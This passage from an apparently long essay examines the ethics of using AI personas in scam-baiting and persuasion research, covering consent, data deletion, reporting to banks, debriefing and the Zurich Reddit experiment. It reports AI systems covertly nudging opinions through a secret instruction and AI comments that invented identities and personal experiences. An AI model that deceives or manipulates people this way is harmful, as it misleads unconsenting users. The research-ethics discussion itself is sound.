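Researchers can also test a model by replaying stored conversations, giving it the beginning of a real exchange to see what it writes next. Velez and colleagues did this with messages their participants had sent before the experiment. With the first draft of the secret instruction, the model brought up basic income in 8 of 40 conversations when arguing for it, but in only 2 of 40 when arguing against it. They revised the instruction until the rates on 100 new openings were 30% and 23%. This reduced a serious imbalance, but the gap was larger in live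 use than in the replays. By the end of the first week, 29% of the people in one group had encountered the topic, compared with 16% in the other.

A scam research team could replay recorded conversations to count harmful drafts before it writes to any strangers. The method works for only one reply at a time, because once Carol writes something the original victim didn't, the scammer's next recorded message is a reply to the victim's words rather than Carol's.

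Old conversations are still private, so a team that wants to replay real transcripts may need to run a model on its own computers. Gressel and colleagues say that ethics prevented them from sending real romance-baiting dialogues to outside companies' content filters, so they generated 250 artificial ones for that test.

### Asking permission first

The moderators of r/changemyview pointed out that OpenAI had tested AI persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. Human evaluators compared its models' replies with those of real users, and OpenAI posted nothing on the forum. This design shows whether readers find the AI's argument more convincing than a human's, but not whether the person who wrote the original post would have changed their mind.

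If a team does need live discussion, it can ask the moderators to announce that some comments in marked threads will come from AI systems in a particular month, without saying which ones, and to explain the results afterwards. Members who object can stay out of those threads. The moderators can't consent for every member, but people would at least have a warning and someone to complain to. Readers would probably be more suspicious than usual, so the results would understate how often an AI passes unnoticed.

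Researchers can seldom get participants' consent in an illicit market. The administrators of a channel that sells video sex chat may profit from the sales, and asking them for permission would expose the study. Even if the platform permits researchers to use its service, it can't consent for the sellers.

Researchers can more easily get consent from the person a scammer is targeting than from the scammer. Hossain and colleagues designed a system that scores an incoming chat for signs of a scam and, if the user agrees, takes over the conversation. The suspected scammer hasn't consented, but the user often knows whether the other person is a cousin, a colleague or a stranger, and can stop a mistake that a university reviewer would miss.

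### When only real offenders will do

One objection to this design is that volunteers and models are not real scammers, who have practice, want money, and in some cases face punishment if they don't get it. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that they "could not ethically include real scammers", so their trial compares a language model with briefly trained university staff instead of professional scammers.

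Research on what offenders are doing now can require live contact with them. A volunteer can't reveal a working mule account, and an archive can't show how scammers will respond to a bank's new warning. The shortage of complete records of long scams is another reason for live contact, as Spokoyny and colleagues argued when they built CHATTERBOX. Researchers should still first ask victims and banks, who may already have the account numbers or transcripts.

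The reply is less convincing for questions about the AI system. Experienced scammers may well be better than volunteers at recognising a bot. But using real offenders makes a study more realistic only if the study measures the relevant outcome, and LURE's payment rate doesn't measure bot recognition either.

Velez and colleagues provide the best evidence that artificial settings can mislead. Their single arranged conversation would have been a very poor guide to the effect of ordinary use, which they learned by running a longer and more natural study with people who had consented. A team that finds its role-play too artificial should try such a study before running one without consent.

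Even when live contact with strangers is necessary, testing prompts first in simulations and with volunteers can reduce it. If those tests eliminate two of three possible prompts, only the third has to be tried on strangers.

### Matching the question to a design

The table gives the least intrusive design that could reasonably answer each question.

| Research question | Least intrusive adequate design | What that design cannot show |
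| --- | --- | --- |
| Will a model run a scam or break its rules? | Simulation with models on both sides | How often real people would be harmed |
| What would the system write in a real scam conversation? | Replay of stored conversations | How the scammer would have answered |
| Can people tell that they are talking to a machine? | Volunteers who know the study is withholding something, with a debriefing | Whether experienced scammers can tell |
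| Can an AI win trust or quietly change opinions? | A long study with consenting participants and a debriefing | The effect on people who don't know they are in a study |
| Are AI-written arguments persuasive on a forum? | Downloaded posts and paid judges, then marked threads with the moderators' permission | The effect on members who suspect nothing |
| How do scammers get from small talk to theft? | Conversations donated by victims, and existing archives | Very recent tactics, and scams whose victims stay silent |
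| Which payment accounts are scammers using now? | Reports from victims and banks; if these fall short, brief live contact with confirmed scammers | Whether the account holder is guilty |
| How do scammers react to a new form of scambaiting? | Live contact with confirmed scammers, after tests on volunteers | Whether real victims lose less money |

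## Handling data, notification and publication

After a live study, researchers hold the words, photographs and account numbers of people who may not know that a study took place. How the researchers handle this material can hurt those people more than the conversation did, and some decisions about it are irreversible.

### Photographs, voices and names

Yao and colleagues saved none of the photographs that sellers sent, deleted their other data after the experiment, and say they shared no information with third parties. But LURE passed images and messages to GPT-4 through OpenAI's servers, so an intimate picture could reach OpenAI before anyone on the team had seen it, and deleting the team's copy would not delete OpenAI's. A team can promise its ethics board that nobody else will see such pictures only if it runs the model on its own computers or keeps the pictures away from the model.

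Spokoyny and colleagues removed phone numbers, account names and other contact details from their transcripts. Their ethics statement doesn't mention faces or voices, which can identify a person just as well. Counterparts sent 13 audio files, nine of which were genuine recordings of someone speaking. A relative or a manager could recognise the voice of any speaker who was a captive. CHATTERBOX had already converted recordings and pictures into text for the language model, so the team could keep the text and delete the originals.

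Deleting the data also prevents anyone else from checking the results. LURE's prices came from 41 conversations although only 38 sellers replied, and without the data, no outsider can find out why. The company behind the email system may still have its records, so somebody could trace the 183 addresses missing from the totals that Siadati and colleagues report. That would require the company's permission, since the researchers obtained the data under a confidentiality agreement.

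Researchers can avoid much of this loss by having a colleague outside the team recalculate the published figures before any data is deleted. They can also keep a table with one row per conversation, giving its length, outcome and type of payment, but no names or wording. A table of 53 rows would probably have settled the question about LURE's prices.

Researchers sometimes need to check whether two scammers gave the same phone number. They can replace each number with a code, but a standard scrambling formula (a hash) isn't enough to hide the numbers. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so anyone could run them all through the formula and look for a match. Adding a key to the formula prevents this as long as the key stays secret, and destroying the key later makes the codes very hard to reverse.

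### Reporting accounts to banks

Suppose a scammer tells Carol to send $2,000 to a particular bank account. If the team alerts the bank that day, its staff may see several strangers paying in and the money leaving within the hour. They can hold the next payment and ask the sender's bank to contact the sender, who may be a real victim. If the team waits until the paper is published, the alert will probably come too late.

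Siadati and colleagues write that the company-run system's findings went "responsibly and promptly" to legal authorities and financial institutions. They mention FS-ISAC, a network financial firms use to exchange warnings. Their ethics passage doesn't describe how anyone confirmed an account before reporting it.

Confirmation matters because a transcript can contain an innocent person's account number. If the widower offers to post Carol a book and the model insists on paying him back, he might type out his bank details, and software that searches for account numbers would flag his message. A scammer who suspects a bot could also supply the number of someone they want to harm, hoping the bank will freeze the account.

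Before a report goes out, a person should read the conversation and check that the counterpart asked for money under a pretext that looks false. If the account number came from an image, that person should also check it against the image, because software can misread a digit. International bank account numbers (IBANs) contain check digits that expose any single wrong digit, but many national account numbers lack this protection.

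The evidence is much stronger if a second scammer gives the same bank account to another persona. The team can report the account before that happens, as long as it tells the bank that the report rests on one conversation and asks it to examine the account's history before freezing anything, since the bank can see payments that the researchers can't. The bank may be legally unable to share what it finds, so the researchers may never learn that they were wrong.

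Yao and colleagues collected 62 payment details. They shared nothing with third parties, so they presumably reported none of them. That was the right choice, because they had no proof that the sellers cheated anyone, and an honest seller who was reported could have lost an income or been prosecuted.

### Signs of captivity, child abuse or immediate danger

The law may require researchers to report some of what they learn. Some U.S. states require any adult who suspects child abuse to report it, while others require this only of certain professions. General duties to report the trafficking of adults are less common. Before the study starts, an ethics board should ask for a lawyer's written advice on reporting duties in the places where the team works. It should also check that the study's privacy rules allow such reports, because a ban on sharing anything with third parties would prohibit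 them.

Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, so researchers can't keep one as evidence or share it for a second opinion. If they receive one, they should stop the system and immediately ask the police, or a hotline such as the one run by the U.S. National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, what to do with the file. They should plan for this case before the study starts, since following a rule to delete every photograph could destroy evidence of a child in danger.

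If an adult seems to be a captive, the team should consult an anti-trafficking organisation even when the evidence is weak, because an unnecessary call does little harm. Going straight to the local police is riskier, because officers have detained trafficked workers as criminals and a failed raid may lead managers to look for whoever talked. The organisation will want to know the person's location, compound and nationality, but the persona shouldn't ask for these details, since a manager may be reading the chat.

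If someone's life is threatened, the team should act without waiting for this advice. If it knows where the person is, it should call the emergency services there. Otherwise it should contact its local police, who can ask the platform to locate the account. Scammers also invent emergencies, and a demand that Carol pay a ransom makes a kidnapping story less believable but doesn't prove it false.

These duties limit how early a team can delete contact details. An analyst who notices a hint in an old transcript that the writer is being held captive can do little if nobody can tell whose transcript it was. The team could store the contact details separately, under a second person's control, and delete them 90 days after the last conversation. By then somebody should have read every transcript for signs of danger.

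### Telling counterparts the truth

Researchers who deceive volunteers often explain the deception afterwards. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), researchers told each participant whether the persuader had been a human or an AI and gave the correct answers to the quiz questions whose answers were already known. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants learned at the end that they had been talking to a language model.

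People who never agreed to take part in a study have an even stronger claim to an explanation. Once they know about the study, they can object, ask the team to delete their data or complain to the ethics board. Notification also helps the team, because a confused reply from an innocent person can alert them to a mistake that the reviewers missed.

But an explanation can endanger a forced worker. If a manager reads that the worker has spent three weeks trying to win a machine's trust, the worker may be punished. Brown University tells its researchers that debriefing is meant to reduce the harm of the deception. A message that might get someone beaten fails that purpose, and researchers can't tell from a chat which scammers are captives.

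The other objections to explaining the study to scammers are weaker. An explanation might provoke retaliation, but the university's research office can send it without naming the researchers. It might also expose the method and warn other scammers. That risk justifies waiting until the study ends, but not withholding the explanation permanently, since publication will expose the method anyway.

For people who have shown signs of scamming, a public notice is better than individual messages. The university's website could list the dates, the platforms and the exact account names of the retired personas, so that nobody mistakes a real person with the same name for one of them. After the Zurich experiment, the Reddit moderators similarly listed 13 of the AI accounts and left the comments up so that members could read them in context.

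### People contacted by mistake

Someone who turns out to be innocent should get an individual explanation as soon as the team is confident of the mistake. The main difficulty is that a message from a stranger claiming to represent a university looks like another scam, so the explanation should contain no link and ask for nothing. The widower's might read: "Carol was not a real person. An AI system wrote her messages for a university study, and we should have ended the conversation sooner. We are sorry." It could then give the study's reference number and suggest that he look up the university's telephone number himself.

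If the conversation lasted weeks, the message should also offer him a call with someone trained to talk to people in distress. The team should delete his transcript unless he agrees to let the team keep it, but should still count him in the number of mistakes it publishes. If the team has reported him to a bank or platform, it must also withdraw the report.

People who chatted for weeks without showing whether they were scammers are a harder case. Telling them about the experiment could endanger anyone being held captive, but saying nothing could leave an innocent person wondering what happened to a friend. A kind goodbye followed by the public notice is probably the least harmful choice, though some innocent people will never see the notice. For people who ignored a single opening text, the notice alone is enough, because a second unwanted message would bother them more than the first did.

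### Should results obtained wrongly be published?

The Zurich researchers decided not to publish their results, but only after a dispute. The forum's moderators had asked the university to prevent publication (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). They argued that a paper would encourage other researchers to intrude on online communities, and that losing the paper was a reasonable consequence of the team's conduct. They also thought the study showed nothing new.

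The university's ethics commission replied that it had no legal power to stop publication, and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. According to The Decoder, the researchers argued that their findings would help people defend themselves against AI manipulation. They later apologised, promised not to publish and permanently stopped using the dataset, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

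The moderators' strongest argument against publication is deterrence. Academics build careers on papers, so refusing to publish one takes away a reason to break the rules. The researchers remained anonymous, and the only formal penalty the moderators reported was a warning to the principal investigator. If the paper had appeared, the team might have faced very little penalty for breaking the forum's rules.

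Some critics also doubted that much would be lost if the study went unpublished. The moderators pointed out that the team had used several models for different parts of the experiment, which made the findings harder to interpret. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss research ethics commission, called the study's scientific quality "more than dubious" and said that "bad science is bad ethics". Peer reviewers would have been well placed to test that criticism if the study had been submitted for publication.

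The decision also failed to keep the results private. The researchers had put a draft online and later withdrew public access, but Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* linked to a saved copy. Anyone can therefore still quote the draft's claim that the AI comments were several times as persuasive as human ones, without any corrections peer review might have brought.

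In *How Far Did They Go?*, other researchers (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later used a language model to label 1,532 comments from an archive that the moderators had released. The AI claimed a social, professional or personal identity in 43% of them and appealed to first-hand experience in 65%. The archive doesn't show which version of the experiment produced each comment, so Jaidka and Ahmed couldn't test whether the AI invented more experiences in personalised comments than in the others. They could probably test this with the withheld data.

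Jaidka and Ahmed defend their use of the comments by arguing that "ignoring such episodes does not mitigate risk", which is a good reason to study what happened. Their claim that the comments contain no personally identifiable information about humans is less certain, because some comments quote the posts they answer, and a reader may be able to find a post's author by searching for the quoted words.

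The American Medical Association says that data from cruel experiments, such as those of the Nazis, should "virtually never be published". It allows an exception only if scientists have rigorously validated the data, no other data of that kind exist, and people would certainly die without the knowledge. The Zurich results would fail this test, but a rule for atrocities seems too strict for comments on Reddit. The association's conditions for using such data fit better. Authors should disclose that the study broke ethical standards, describe how, give compelling reasons for using the data, and pay respect to the people the study harmed.

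Editors sometimes act on less serious violations. In one case, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advised that a formal reprimand of the researchers over missing ethics approval was enough reason to retract their article. Ethics approval doesn't always prevent retraction, either. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* (2025) describes another Reddit study, whose researchers said they had ethical approval but retracted their paper after the study distressed the community involved.

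It was right that the Zurich researchers lost their paper, but the public should still get a full account of the experiment. The university or another independent body could publish the prompts, the number of users, the changes to the approved plan and the complaints. It could also let other researchers apply to use the data if the forum agreed. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) condemns the experiment and also calls for more transparency about experiments on the public. A full account would serve that aim without rewarding the researchers. The same solution would suit a scam study that deceived people without proper approval.

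### Details that would help scammers

Publishing even an ethical study can do harm, and USENIX asks authors to consider the effects of publication as well as those of the research. Spokoyny and colleagues reveal that their personas refuse gift cards, insist on using WhatsApp and never give out their own WhatsApp number. A scammer could use these habits to test for a bot. The researchers also explain how their accounts avoided the platforms' bot detection, and this information is just as useful to someone running fake accounts for fraud.

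To judge the results, readers need to know that such rules existed, but few need the exact wording. A team can share the full prompts with peer reviewers and with other researchers who agree to keep them private, then publish them once its system no longer uses them. Describing the scammers' own tactics carries less risk because practised scammers already know them. Researchers should still paraphrase any unusual sentence that would let a manager recognise the worker who wrote it.

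Companies whose services scammers use should hear about a problem before the public does. Security researchers normally warn those responsible for a flaw before publishing it, but the practice isn't yet universal. Koch, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, examined 19 privacy papers and found only 4 that reported giving such a warning. Yao and colleagues published the name and technical identifier of the Mugua Video app, which took payments through Alipay. If they really shared nothing with third parties, Alipay could have learned of their findings only from the paper.

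### When something goes wrong

Researchers need a procedure for handling mistakes before any occur. A scam study could model its deadlines on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, although that law doesn't govern conversations with scammers. Since 11 September 2026, the act has required a warning within 24 hours when attackers exploit a flaw in a digital product, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

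| Step | Deadline | What the team does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 24 hours after the system acts | Reads every message, report and form that went out without review, and pauses the system if it finds a mistake |
| Notice | 24 hours after detection | Tells the affected person and the ethics board; if a message could endanger a captive, an anti-trafficking organisation decides whether to send one |
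| Correction | 72 hours after detection | Withdraws false statements and reports, and asks each recipient to confirm the withdrawal |
| Public report | 30 days after detection | Publishes what happened, how long it went unnoticed and what has changed, without identifying anyone |

These limits are strict but realistic for a small study. Anthropic took more than a week after discovering the false tip to tell the Philadelphia police, while this procedure would have allowed three days. Thirty days for the public report gives the team time to find the cause and check that the report won't expose the person harmed.

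The plan must also name the person responsible for each step and a replacement in case that person leaves. In the Zurich case, the university said the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, and responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that when journalists wrote to the researchers' anonymous email address, the researchers referred them to the university. A Reddit user with a complaint could easily have gone back and forth between the two without getting an answer.

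Suppose the software does report the widower's account on a Monday, after he has offered to post Carol the book. Someone reading the log on Tuesday sees the mistake. By Wednesday the team has told him and the ethics board, and by Friday it has withdrawn the report and asked the bank to confirm that it has lifted any restriction on his account. If the bank can't discuss a customer's account with outsiders, the university gives him a signed letter to show the bank.
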